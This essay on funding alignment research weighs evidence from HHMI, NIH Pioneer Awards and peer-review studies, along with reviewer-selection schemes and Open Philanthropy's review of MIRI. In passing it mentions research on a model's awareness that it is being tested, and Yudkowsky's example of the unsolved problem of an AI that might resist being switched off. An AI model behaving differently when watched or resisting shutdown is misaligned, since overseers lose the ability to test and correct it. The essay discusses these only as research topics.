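Even if the appointment caused the whole increase, the reason might have been the money rather than the tolerance of failure. HHMI scientists had large budgets as well as freedom and time, and nobody in the study received one without the others. According to the study, HHMI scientists did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded ones.

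Azoulay and colleagues reply that papers per dollar is a poor measure if good ideas are scarce, because a funder may have to pay a great deal for each additional one. Earlier research on NIH grants had also found that more money did little to increase citations, though they warn against applying that result to scientists as distinguished as those they studied. The pattern of gains supports their argument, because ordinary and outstanding papers should have increased by similar proportions if the money had only allowed laboratories to do more of the same work, and they didn't. Talented students also prefer to join HHMI laboratories, however, and may account for some of the difference. The 73 HHMI scientists trained 83 people who later won one of the five early-career prizes, while the 393 controls trained 90.

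The prestige of an appointment seems to matter less. In another study, Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang examined papers that HHMI scientists had published before they were appointed. If prestige attracted citations, those papers should have gained many more after the announcement, but the increase was very modest. Of the 73 HHMI scientists, 59 had written papers with someone in the control group, but this is not a serious problem either, because it would tend to help the controls and make HHMI look less effective than it was.

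It is much less certain that a larger programme would do as well. Only exceptional scientists were eligible, so the results may not apply to the larger number of scientists who are good but not exceptional. The reviews also take up much of leading scientists' time, and according to the paper, the quality of the feedback might fall if HHMI expanded drastically.

The difference between the two kinds of funding has also narrowed since the 1990s. The paper describes a typical NIH grant as lasting three years, based on grants that began between 1970 and 2002. According to Nintil, fewer than a tenth of the standard grants now run for three years or less. HHMI's terms have also lengthened, but a scientist who turns down HHMI today and relies on NIH gives up less security than the study's controls did.

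### The Pioneer Award

In 2004, NIH started its own five-year person-based program, the Director's Pioneer Award, because its ordinary panels were avoiding risky work. Applicants write a five-page essay and need no preliminary data, and a panel interviews the finalists. Unlike HHMI, the award requires research that departs substantially from anything the applicant has done before. The first awards paid $500,000 a year.

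NIH commissioned an evaluation of the first 35 Pioneer Awards, made from 2004 to 2006 at a total cost of $87.5 million. Anderson (2013) summarised the results for NIH in *Evaluation of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award Program‐DP1*. The evaluators analysed more than 20,000 publications, using expert ratings as well as citations. For the ratings, they collected up to five of each researcher's most important papers, removed the names of the funders, and had 94 experts rate how influential and innovative the work was.

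The table combines Anderson's results with Ricón's reading of the full evaluation.

| Compared with | Result for the Pioneers |
|---|---|
| 35 standard NIH grants to scientists of similar field, career stage and institution | More papers per award but no more per dollar; clearly higher expert ratings |
| 30 random sets of standard NIH grants, each costing as much as all the Pioneer Awards | About half as many papers and fewer citations than most sets, but more citations for the best papers |
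| 39 HHMI Investigators chosen in 2005 | Fewer papers and citations but no fewer per dollar; no statistically significant difference in expert ratings |
| Finalists who did not receive the award | More highly cited papers, though the Pioneers also had slightly better records beforehand |

The expert ratings are the best evidence for the award. As Ricón describes them, a Pioneer in the bottom quarter of the group did about as well as a matched grantee in the top quarter. The experts did not know who had funded the work, so they could not favour it for that reason, although they may have recognised some of the papers. But the matched grants together had only about half the budget of the Pioneer Awards, so again, as Anderson says, either money or freedom could explain the difference.

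Ordinary grants would do better on papers per dollar. A funder hoping for a few outstanding results would care more about top papers per dollar, which Ricón could not find in the evaluation.

The experts rated the HHMI Investigators' work about equal to that of the researchers given five years of freedom, but the comparison came too early to tell whether a second or third term was worth paying for. These Investigators had joined in 2005, and the evaluation used data up to about 2011. That is only a year or two past the stage of the appointment at which earlier HHMI cohorts began to outperform their controls.

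An earlier NIH report, which Ricón also discusses, included interviews with 21 Pioneers. Seven had changed what they planned to study, and six thought their project had failed. The failures suggest that the scheme did fund some risky work.

The same report covers what happened to applicants whom NIH turned down. About 80 percent pursued their idea at least in part, and 24 percent pursued it completely, either with other grants or without funding. For these people, the award would have changed the scale or speed of the work more than its direction. Some reviewers had rejected proposals because they expected another funder to support them. Alignment researchers have fewer alternatives. A biologist who is turned down for a Pioneer Award usually keeps a laboratory and a salary, whereas an independent alignment researcher who doesn't get a grant may have to leave the field. An appointment could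 therefore make more difference in alignment research than in biology, though nobody has measured this.

### Larger schemes and newer studies

Evidence from the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) would be more relevant to the question of scale. NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences uses this award to support a laboratory's overall programme of research, usually for five years, instead of funding each project separately. It goes to many ordinary successful grantees as well as the most celebrated, and its budgets are closer to those of standard grants. Comparing MIRA holders with similar scientists on project grants could therefore come closer to isolating the effect of freedom. It would provide less evidence about long appointments, because MIRA's term is no longer than that of many standard grants.

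NIH also employs about 1,200 senior scientists in its own laboratories, with full salaries and no need to apply for grants. Studying them could show what happens when support lasts for a whole career, but Azoulay and Danielle Li, in a 2020 review that Ricón cites, knew of no empirical study comparing this arrangement with outside grants. Ricón made a rough comparison of Nobel Prizes per scientist, and NIH's own staff did better than NIH-funded researchers in general but worse than HHMI Investigators. This is weak evidence, because the comparison divides prizes won over many decades by recent staff numbers, and because HHMI recruits people who are already on their way to such prizes. Ricón also found no analysis of whether Canada's seven-year Foundation Grants, which have since ended, led to better science.

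UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's national research funder, has commissioned two relevant studies, but neither seems to have reported results yet. In *People or Projects (PoP)?*, Ohid Yaqub and colleagues are investigating different styles of funding (UKRI, *Metascience Unit research grants successful applicants*, 2025). *Tracking stars and unicorns* aims to estimate the return on funding individuals through fellowships (UKRI, *Data for Metascience successful research projects*, 2025).

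*Tracking stars and unicorns* could avoid one of the main weaknesses of the HHMI study. According to the project's record at the University of Bristol, the researchers will follow both successful and unsuccessful applicants for UKRI funding. Unsuccessful applicants are weaker on average, but they entered the same competition. The IDA Science and Technology Policy Institute used a stricter version of this design for NIH's New Innovator Award for early-career scientists. It compared the 115 winners from 2007 to 2009 with 120 applicants who scored well in the same rounds but did not win.

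### What carries over to alignment research

Nobody could repeat the HHMI study in the same form on alignment researchers. Identifying the top 1 percent of papers by citations requires many comparable papers from the same year and a database of their citations. Alignment researchers publish much of their work as forum posts, company reports, software and datasets, which such databases cover poorly or not at all. A count limited to journals and conferences would make a researcher who switched from writing papers to building tools look inactive.

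Citations would also sometimes reward the wrong research. A paper that extends a popular research agenda has a ready audience, while the first paper of a new agenda may have almost none for years. Biology has this problem too, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that both humdrum research and breakthroughs collect citations. But biology has enough researchers, and enough agreement about what counts as a result, that a surprising discovery can attract followers fairly quickly. In a pre-paradigmatic field, a low count may mean only that few people share the author's assumptions.

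The measures of whether researchers changed direction would be easier to adapt. Alignment research has no equivalent of the National Library of Medicine's keywords, but software can extract concepts from text, and *Tracking stars and unicorns* plans to do this with titles and abstracts. The same method would work on forum posts and technical reports. It could show whether appointees had moved to new questions, but not whether the move was good.

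Expert ratings would also be easier to transfer to alignment research than citation counts, because a researcher can submit five pieces of work of any kind. But the Pioneer evaluation's criteria would need to change. One mark of an extremely innovative approach was conflict with prevailing wisdom, and alignment researchers agree on too little to have much prevailing wisdom. Hiding the source of funding would also achieve less in a small field, where reviewers can often guess who wrote a piece and who funds the author.

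The delay of four to five years is a reason not to judge a new scheme too soon, but the delay may differ in alignment research. In biology, part of it comes from learning new techniques, breeding animals and training staff. An alignment researcher who works with existing models can often run an experiment in days, so good results might appear sooner. Theoretical work, or a move into an unfamiliar branch of the field, could take as long as in biology.

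At the first review, HHMI looks mainly for new and uncertain projects, and this may be the most useful practice to copy. A funder of alignment research could do the same without an agreed measure of success, but it would still need judges who could tell a serious new project from an aimless one.

Unlike most alignment researchers, the people in these studies were also established scientists with laboratories. So few of them left science that Azoulay and colleagues could not use departure as a measure of failure. In alignment research, people on short grants often leave for a company or another career, so the main benefit of a long appointment might be that good researchers stay. None of these studies measured that benefit, which a long appointment could provide even if researchers did not explore more boldly.

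An alignment funder could learn something about both effects by recording each finalist's plans at the time of application, then asking appointees and unsuccessful finalists some years later where they had worked and what they had done. Ricón would go further and have funders select partly at random, for instance among finalists the judges cannot choose between. This would remove the doubt about whether appointees had more promise to begin with, in ways the records don't show. Small numbers would still be a problem, as they were even in the much larger HHMI study. If a scheme doubled the number of top results from its ten appointees, a count of those results would probably still not distinguish the improvement from chance.

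## Choosing people when few judges are neutral

A neutral reviewer has to understand the work and have no stake in the verdict. A large discipline such as cell biology has many such people. In alignment research, the people who understand a line of work best are usually those who do it themselves, so they are often the candidate's colleagues, rivals, employers or funders. Reviewers with fewer ties to the candidate have less of a stake, but they usually know less about the work.

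A researcher at an AI company may know an experiment's weak points better than anyone and also hope to hire the person who ran it. Someone who has spent five years on one research agenda can judge work within it in detail, but has a reason to want that agenda to grow. A machine learning professor with no interest in alignment has no such reason, but may not see why the question matters.

The field's grantmakers are also close to the people they judge. Many did AI safety research for a few years and then joined a funder through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. One critic went through staff profiles at five funders, including Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, and found nobody who had made grants at a foundation outside the movement. The critic also complained that the funders applied no formal criteria to most grants in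 AI governance, which concerns laws and institutions more than technical research. The critic isn't neutral either, having built up an advocacy group with money from such donors. Some researchers believe grantmakers understand technical work well enough to pick out what is useful, while others think they rely on superficial signs of quality.

### What close reviewers know and whom they favour

Excluding everyone with a stake can make decisions worse. In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2013) linked almost 100,000 NIH applications to the committees that scored them. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. She measured quality by the number of citations to papers on the proposed research. She could do this even for rejected applications, because applicants had often nearly finished the research and published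 it anyway.

Reviewers cite good scientists more often, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with merit. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who were cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary ones, but the two groups have similar scientific records.

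Each additional permanent member close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 21.4 percent. Li attributes 0.5 points of this to bias, which has the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. But close reviewers were also better at telling good applications from bad ones. An extra 100 citations raised the chance of funding by 1.09 points if the close reviewer was a permanent member, and by 0.67 points if the close reviewer was temporary.

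Li estimated that if NIH had treated applicants close to permanent members like any others, the quality of the research it funded would have fallen by 2 to 3 percent. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), she concludes that the benefits of close reviewers' expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from their bias.

The result may not hold in alignment research. NIH bars an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing or voting on the application, so Li measured only the milder bias of reviewers who use the applicant's work in their own. An average meeting also had 30 reviewers, only two of whom had cited a given applicant. On a panel of alignment researchers, most people competent to judge a candidate might be close to that candidate, so a strict conflict rule could leave nobody who understood the work.

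Bias can also do harm before anyone applies. In *When the Experts Are Biased* (Love, Kellogg Insight), Li says that people who expect bias may put less effort into their research and applications. An alignment researcher who expects a panel to favour one agenda could join that agenda. The panel would then see few alternatives, and its members might conclude that few exist.

### How far reviewers agree

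Even reviewers with no stake often disagree about the same application. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,284 of the 134,991 reviews it collected from four Norwegian funders. It measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. A reliability of 1 would mean that reviewers always gave the same application the same score, and researchers commonly call 0.75 good.

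| Funder | Reliability of one review | Average reviews per application | Reliability of their average | Reviews needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 4.7 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 0.26 | 4.5 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council | 0.23 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.18 | 4.6 | 0.50 | 14 |

The last column uses a standard formula. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Each added review raises reliability by less than the one before.

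An alignment funder could probably get that many reviews. If it had 20 finalists and wanted 11 reviews of each, 30 reviewers would each have to read seven or eight applications. Making the reviews independent would be harder. Ten people who share a research agenda share its assumptions, so they may agree closely and all be wrong. Their scores would look more reliable than those of a mixed panel without being more accurate.

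Choosing specialists as reviewers wouldn't bring agreement either. Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists' scores differed by about 15 percent more than those of general panel members, though they had expected specialists to agree more. Specialists may notice more questions on which informed people disagree, or funders may send them the most complex applications. Replacing unusually harsh or generous reviewers also wouldn't help much, because stable differences between individuals accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

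These reviewers were scoring applications for projects. Reviewers might agree more about people, because a long record gives them more evidence than a plan does. But they could also agree because they rely on the same easy signs of merit, such as a famous supervisor or a long list of publications.

### Judging the person instead of the plan

HHMI's selectors have to decide whether a candidate's past work was good, though they don't have to predict whether a particular experiment will work. In alignment research, judging past work requires the same neutral judges as judging a proposal, and there are few of them. Selecting people rather than projects also gives more weight to reputation, which can be unfair for reasons unrelated to the work.

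Canada provides some evidence on this risk. In 2014, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR), the country's federal funder of medical research, split its open grants into two schemes. The quality of the proposed science made up 75 percent of an application's score in the Project scheme, while the applicant's leadership and expertise made up 75 percent in the Foundation scheme. *Are gender gaps due to evaluations of the applicant or the science?* (Witteman, Hendricks and colleagues, 2019) used the change as a natural experiment, analysing 23,918 applications from 7,093 people, including some from the years before the split.

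*Gender gaps in research funding are due to less favorable assessment* (2019) reports that men's success rate was 0.9 percentage points higher than women's when reviewers mainly judged the science (the Project scheme), and 4 points higher when they mainly judged the applicant (the Foundation scheme). The gap widened because women did worse in Foundation. According to the limbic's *Why female researchers are less successful in grant applications*, women's success rate was 12.1 percent in Project and 8.8 percent in Foundation, while men's was almost the same in both, at 12.9 and 12.7 percent.

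Witteman and her co-authors concluded that reviewers assessed women less favourably as scientists, and advised funders to concentrate on the science. However, applicants were not randomly assigned to the schemes, so the women who applied to Foundation may have differed from those who applied to Project. Even a fair assessment of past achievement can favour men if they had more money and help earlier in their careers. But a candidate who lost a post because of that disadvantage would be no better off than one who lost it because of biased reviewers. A later review, *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, reports a similar pattern in most studies, with women doing about as well as men unless reviewers concentrate on the researcher.

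CIHR later introduced unconscious bias training and began using gender quotas in the Foundation scheme, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant reviewers ‘biased’ against female scientists, study finds*. The natural experiment covers only applications up to 2016, so it cannot show whether the gender gap contributed to CIHR's decision to end the scheme.

The Canadian evidence is a reason for an alignment funder to have judges read a candidate's work before they discuss the candidate. Judges who hadn't read the work would have only the candidate's reputation to judge by. A limit of five pieces of work, like HHMI's, would make the reading practical.

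### Panels and outside scientists

A panel of senior alignment researchers would come closest to HHMI's own method. Its members would know the subject, but each would also be deciding how much competition their own approach should face. The usual practice of averaging reviewers' scores may also favour conventional proposals, as Azoulay and Li explain in *Scientific Grant Funding*, because original ones are more likely to attract a bad review, and applicants complain that one bad review is enough to get a proposal rejected.

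Venture capitalists often let one partner champion an early-stage start-up, even if the others are unconvinced. They more often require a majority or a consensus for mature firms. An alignment panel could likewise let each member champion one candidate. This would protect unusual work, but it would also let each member appoint an ally, so the panel would need a rule against championing co-authors, employees and former students.

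Scientists from outside the field would have less of a stake, but they can detect careless work more easily than they can recognise important work. A mathematician can check an alignment theorist's proof, and a statistician can check whether an experiment supports its conclusion. But they may not be able to tell whether the result bears on how real AI systems will behave, which is the point alignment researchers themselves dispute most.

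Their advice also matters little if insiders are free to ignore it. In a 2017 competition in Kazakhstan with 4,488 applications, anonymous experts scored each proposal, then panels of local science managers made the decisions. *Negotiating science funding* (Medeuov, Rodionova and colleagues, 2025) found that the experts' scores did little to explain which proposals won, and that organisational closeness to the decision-makers mattered most. A private alignment funder could have the same problem if its staff made the final choice among people they knew.

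### Nominators, a single selector and a crowd

*Alignment Fellowship*, a proposal on the web forum LessWrong, prompted an argument over several other methods. The proposer was considering paying about three people for two years each to work on whatever they saw fit. The money was mainly for people who wanted to work on existential risk but had to spend much of their time on something else to earn a living. It would come with no conditions, and so no review at the end. Anyone could nominate anyone, including themselves. Each member of the Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment research, would have one vote, which they could pass to someone else, and the top three nominees would receive the money.

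The vote would save applicants paperwork and would not depend on a few grantmakers, but several commenters thought it would reward self-promotion. They argued that a single vote might go well, but that in later rounds people would write posts to win votes, making the forum worse for discussing research. The method also assumes that the average member can tell who will do good research, which is a different skill from doing it. Some alignment researchers worry that the typical researcher in a field decides which work becomes popular, even when the best researchers know better. Under a one-person-one-vote rule, typical members would also decide who is appointed.

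One commenter suggested secret nominators instead. The donor would choose about ten people with different views who were not candidates themselves, and each would name one candidate for each place. The nominators' identities would be kept secret, even from each other, so candidates could not lobby them and they could not follow each other's lead. The donor would then make the final choice. The proposer liked the secrecy but admitted to being unable to judge the finalists beyond a "vibe-check". The commenters did not discuss one drawback of secrecy, which is that outsiders could not notice if a nominator was the candidate's business partner or former supervisor.

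Another option is to trust one person to choose. A commenter praised the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, for which a donor chose a venture capitalist to find people worth supporting and then mostly didn't interfere. The same commenter had once paid about $12,000 for a mathematics PhD to study for a year. The recipient went on to discover "glitch tokens", strings of text that make language models behave strangely, and the write-up was for a time among the most popular research posts on the Alignment Forum. So a well-informed individual can find a cheap opportunity that others have missed, but it's hard to know how often this happens, since people seldom mention the grants that led nowhere. A single selector will also miss whole groups of people they don't know and approaches they don't understand.

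Someone else proposed using a prediction market to apply the judgement of a few well-known researchers to thousands of proposals they were too busy to read. People would bet on which proposals a chosen researcher would like most, and the donor would fund the top-ranked proposals unless the researcher objected. The reply was that the donor would be paying for the researcher's opinions, including their blind spots, because traders would lose money by backing any idea the researcher was likely to misjudge.

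In an older exchange among people interested in alignment, one participant suggested that donors choose people themselves, trusting their own and their friends' evaluations of technical work, and give awards or tenure instead of grants. A prospective donor answered that it would be embarrassing to pay for someone's tenure after misjudging the person's ability or motives. The donor also distrusted intuition in a field where feedback is so slow. The adviser thought people too often hide behind procedures they can defend, and so avoid responsibility for solving the problem.

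They came closer to agreement once they separated the two suggestions. The donor thought that an existing charity could replace some of its grants with awards or tenure without asking individual donors to choose the recipients. This would also avoid a tax problem. Donors in the United States who pay researchers directly get no tax deduction, which the donor estimated could reduce the funding by up to 40 percent. Under this compromise, the charity's staff and the experts they consult would still choose the recipients. They could base an award on finished work, but to grant tenure they would also have to predict how good a researcher's future work would be.

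Smaller payments would reduce the cost of choosing the wrong person. Commenters on *Alignment Fellowship* suggested about $75,000 a year, or even $20,000 to $25,000 a year for three years as a minimal safety net for more people. An HHMI-style appointment commits far more to each person, so a funder has more reason to worry about choosing badly.

### Weighting judges by how far others trust them

The most elaborate suggestion in the comments on *Alignment Fellowship* was to adapt EigenTrust, a method for calculating reputations in a network. Invited researchers would rate each other's judgement of people, and separately rate how much each other's research agendas reduced the risk of catastrophe. A rating would count for more if it came from someone whose judgement other trusted people rated highly. A newcomer could gain influence quickly by impressing one respected researcher. Another commenter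 noted that public ratings would give people a reason to rate carefully, because careless ratings would make them look like poor judges.

The commenter who suggested the method expected it to make cliques visible without favouring them. A simple version of the calculation suggests that it could favour them. Suppose there are two camps, theorists and empirical researchers, and each person divides a fixed amount of trust among all the raters. Theorists give 20 percent of their trust to the other camp, and empirical researchers give 10 percent of theirs to theorists. If *x* is the theorists' share of the total weight, the calculation settles where

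*x* = 0.8*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 1/3. More generally, if theorists give away a share *a* and empirical researchers give away a share *b*, the theorists end up with *b* / (*a* + *b*). The camp that keeps more trust for itself gains influence, whatever its size and however good its judgement. Fixed starting weights for known researchers would soften the effect, but someone would then have to choose those researchers.

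### A lottery above a threshold

A lottery is meant for cases where judges cannot reliably rank the best candidates. The funder removes the weak candidates and draws names from the rest. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones, and more expertise made no difference. Part of this gap may be due to chance, because two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same ones. Still, the figures suggest that a panel could set a low threshold for entry with some confidence.

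The evidence on ranking above the threshold is mixed. Arturo Casadevall and colleagues found that among the top 20 percent of NIH grants, scores did very little to predict which would become the most cited, according to Lab Manager's *Researchers peer review system for awarding NIH grants is flawed*. But Azoulay and Li cite an earlier study by Li and Leila Agha, which found that reviewers' scores predicted later output better than publication records alone, and that human judgement added most among the top-scoring applications. If that also holds for alignment research, a lottery would waste some of what the judges know. It would at least stop them from favouring friends in the final ranking, though they could still favour them when deciding who passes.

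### Two candidates, three methods

An invented example shows how much the choice of method could matter. One candidate is a theorist who has no journal papers but has published a series of long forum posts about how an advanced system might reason about its own goals. The other is an empirical researcher with many papers on experiments with current models. Alignment theorists give the first candidate 7 out of 7 and the second 4. Empirical alignment researchers give them 3 and 6, and scientists from outside the field give them 2 and 6.

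| Method | Theorist | Empirical researcher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside scientists only | 2.0 | 6.0 | Empirical researcher |
| Trust-weighted ratings, theorists hold one third of the weight | 4.3 | 5.3 | Empirical researcher |
| Trust-weighted ratings, theorists hold two thirds | 5.7 | 4.7 | Theorist |
| Lottery, all three groups count equally, pass mark 4 | 4.0 | 5.3 | Even chance |
| Lottery, as above, pass mark 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.3 | Empirical researcher |

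The candidates and their scores are the same in every row. Under trust-weighting, the winner changes when the theorists' share of the weight passes one half, and that share depends on how generously each camp weights the other. The lottery is less neutral than it looks, because moving the pass mark by half a point removes the theorist from the draw. By choosing the judges or the pass mark, the funder therefore decides how much to value theory, perhaps without noticing.

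A funder could make that decision openly by settling the mix of judges before it knows who the candidates are. It could also let anyone with one strong champion into the final draw, which would give both candidates an even chance. Outside scientists would still check the champion's claims for errors, and a conflict-of-interest rule would bar people from championing their associates. The theorist would need to convince one competent person instead of the average judge. A few weak candidates would also get through, and each would be an expensive mistake because the appointments last seven years.

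## Judging a term's work without agreed standards

Renewal should be easier to judge than initial selection, because reviewers can assess work already done instead of guessing what a candidate will do. HHMI's panels read five papers that the Investigator has chosen and consider what came of them. This works if the important results are visible by the end of the term and the reviewers can recognise them. Alignment research may meet neither condition, because much of it concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet, and competent people disagree about what would count as progress in the meantime.

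### Four standards of progress

Many empirical researchers look for measured improvement on current models. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about a popular tool for studying neural networks, says that most papers on the tool relied on indirect measures. It argues that without measurable gains on a useful real-world task, it isn't clear whether researchers are making progress. Researchers who disagree about most other things can still check such a gain, though they may not agree that it will carry over to much more capable systems.

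Other researchers want to understand how models work inside. Developers train large language models without knowing how the models arrive at their answers, so these researchers consider an accurate description of the internal computation to be progress even before anyone has a use for it. Nanda (2025) calls this goal reverse-engineering in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to share it.

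Theorists look for concepts and theorems that would hold for systems far more capable than today's. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016) reproduces an email in which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, described this standard. He wrote that progress "mainly looks like progress in conceptual clarity". In his example, researchers first have to see that nobody knows how to make an AI indifferent to whether people switch it off. They then solve the problem for an idealised system with unlimited computing power, and only much later for the machine learning methods of the day. He expected the useful ideas to be so simple that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem would think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

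A more practical standard is whether developers use the work. Nanda cites Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. In that research, directly adjusting a Claude Sonnet model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. A developer's use of a method is strong evidence that it works on real systems, but companies also prefer methods that are cheap and fit their current products, and research on systems that don't exist yet has no users.

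An appointee who proved a deep theorem about ideal reasoning could therefore satisfy Yudkowsky but fail the other three tests. Some researchers go further and say that no existing body of journals, conferences or professors can judge work on the central problems, because none focuses on those problems. They want funders to tell recipients this explicitly.

### Whether the field already has a paradigm

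Others think this exaggerates the confusion. Kuhn called research within an accepted framework "normal science", and one experienced alignment researcher has argued that much useful alignment work is already of this kind. In this researcher's view, mentors have promising ideas that need steady development more than they need a new framework, and most people who could get into a machine learning PhD could help if they were mentored well. The researcher conceded that the frameworks were mainly in the mentors' heads, but hoped newcomers would soon be able to learn them from written material.

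Nanda's team provides a more recent argument for this view. It now picks proxy tasks, problems that researchers can test on today's models and that resemble a specific safety problem expected later. If researchers accept a set of such tasks, a renewal panel can check whether the appointee's method beat the best simple alternative. This is close to what a panel of biologists does.

MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* takes the opposite view, that most of the field works on topics unrelated to the core difficulties or assumes those difficulties away. A commenter on the update compared this to the late nineteenth century, when physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. To outsiders, conceptual progress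 often looks like somebody "doing some weird thing over there" until the result suddenly makes sense to everyone.

Both sides may be right about different parts of the field. Researchers can use shared methods to determine whether a technique works on current models, so retrospective review looks feasible for much empirical work. But a panel comparing an empirical researcher with a theorist also has to judge whether success on current models matters for later ones, which those methods can't determine.

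### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

The most thorough public attempt by outsiders to judge alignment theory dates from 2016, when Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI. MIRI was spending about $2 million a year, mostly on Agent Foundations, a mathematical research agenda on idealised reasoners. Open Philanthropy found this work especially hard to evaluate. It asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, much as HHMI asks for five papers.

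Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) shared the reviewing with seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the advisers and staff then met for a day. The outside reviewers assessed the argument, its novelty and difficulty, and its contribution to the theory of reasoning. The advisers also judged, as separate questions, how far the results advanced MIRI's own agenda and how much they would help with the risks from AI.

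Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers the published work. One paper presented a system that can reason about its own proofs. Another assigned probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The third was about predicting the results of long computations when the answers arrive late. The table also shows the probability that Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had given to a good verdict from an outside reviewer.

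| Paper | Outside reviewers | Open Philanthropy's advisers | Soares's forecast of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | An important milestone; about 20 people in the world could start such a project | One found it about as promising as other safety research, one less promising than usual | 10% |
| *Inductive Coherence* | One did not find it particularly interesting; one was "not extremely impressed" | Of average promise or less | 20% |
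| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | One found gaps in the proofs; one thought it added very little | Of average promise or less | 8% |

The reviewers agreed more about the overall quality than about the details. One outside reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and then a month or two to write a correct proof. They also disagreed about a matter of fact. One believed nobody else had studied unbounded delays, while the other named an earlier paper whose results already allowed for them.

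The advisers mainly doubted the agenda's relevance. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic, and Open Philanthropy recognised that this could reflect deeper understanding. An adviser who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* suggested a list of better approaches to the same problem, including papers by Christiano and Steinhardt, but warned that the list was very biased.

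Soares replied that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was compelling alone. One method respected the logical relations between statements and the other learned from patterns, but surprisingly, the simplest versions of the two did not fit together. MIRI's attempts to combine them led to "logical induction", a more general method that it hadn't yet published. Reviewers who read one paper at a time could easily miss this connection. A renewal panel for alignment researchers should therefore ask how the submitted pieces are connected, as well as what each achieved.

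MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. If so, the review was almost no evidence of progress either way. For example, if reviewers have a 0.8 probability of being unimpressed whether or not there has been progress, an unimpressed reviewer doesn't change the odds of progress. But the reviewers distinguished between papers and praised the technical quality of the one on self-reasoning proofs, so their verdicts were not automatic. Those verdicts were better evidence about technical quality than about relevance.

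Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had limited potential. The advisers compared the combined output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy still gave $500,000, rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years that would have let MIRI expand as fast as possible. It made the grant partly because it was unsure of its own verdict, because MIRI had helped explain the alignment problem early on, and because it valued having people in the field who think differently. It expected to renew the grant after a year, but said support beyond two or three years would probably need a stronger case for the research.

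### How one reviewer changed the decision

About a year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* announced the larger grant, $3.75 million over three years, or two and a half times as much per year. The main reason was one machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, and both a close adviser and the wider machine learning community considered them outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's work. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

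On balance, the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. It claimed only that MIRI's research had a better-supported chance of being extremely valuable, not that it was probably valuable. A funder that averaged its reviewers' scores would have reached a different decision. However, outsiders could not check the argument. When a critic asked for the evaluation criteria, Open Philanthropy replied that it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning.

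Later events don't settle who was right. Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million over two years in 2019. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) then reported less concrete progress than expected on the research directions MIRI had described in 2018, and said MIRI was scaling them back. Soares wrote that the effort had "largely failed". But this was an engineering-heavy programme begun in 2017, and the enthusiastic reviewer had praised the earlier theoretical work. General support, like an appointment, let the recipients change direction, so a review of their past results was a poor guide to what the money would pay for.

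Some later evidence supports the sceptical advisers. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until artificial general intelligence, within the 20 years that had worried the advisers. MIRI has since made policy and communications its priority.

### Sparse autoencoders

The standing of an empirical agenda can change just as much, and faster. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can understand, such as a topic or an intention. The main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were once to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do further basic research on them.

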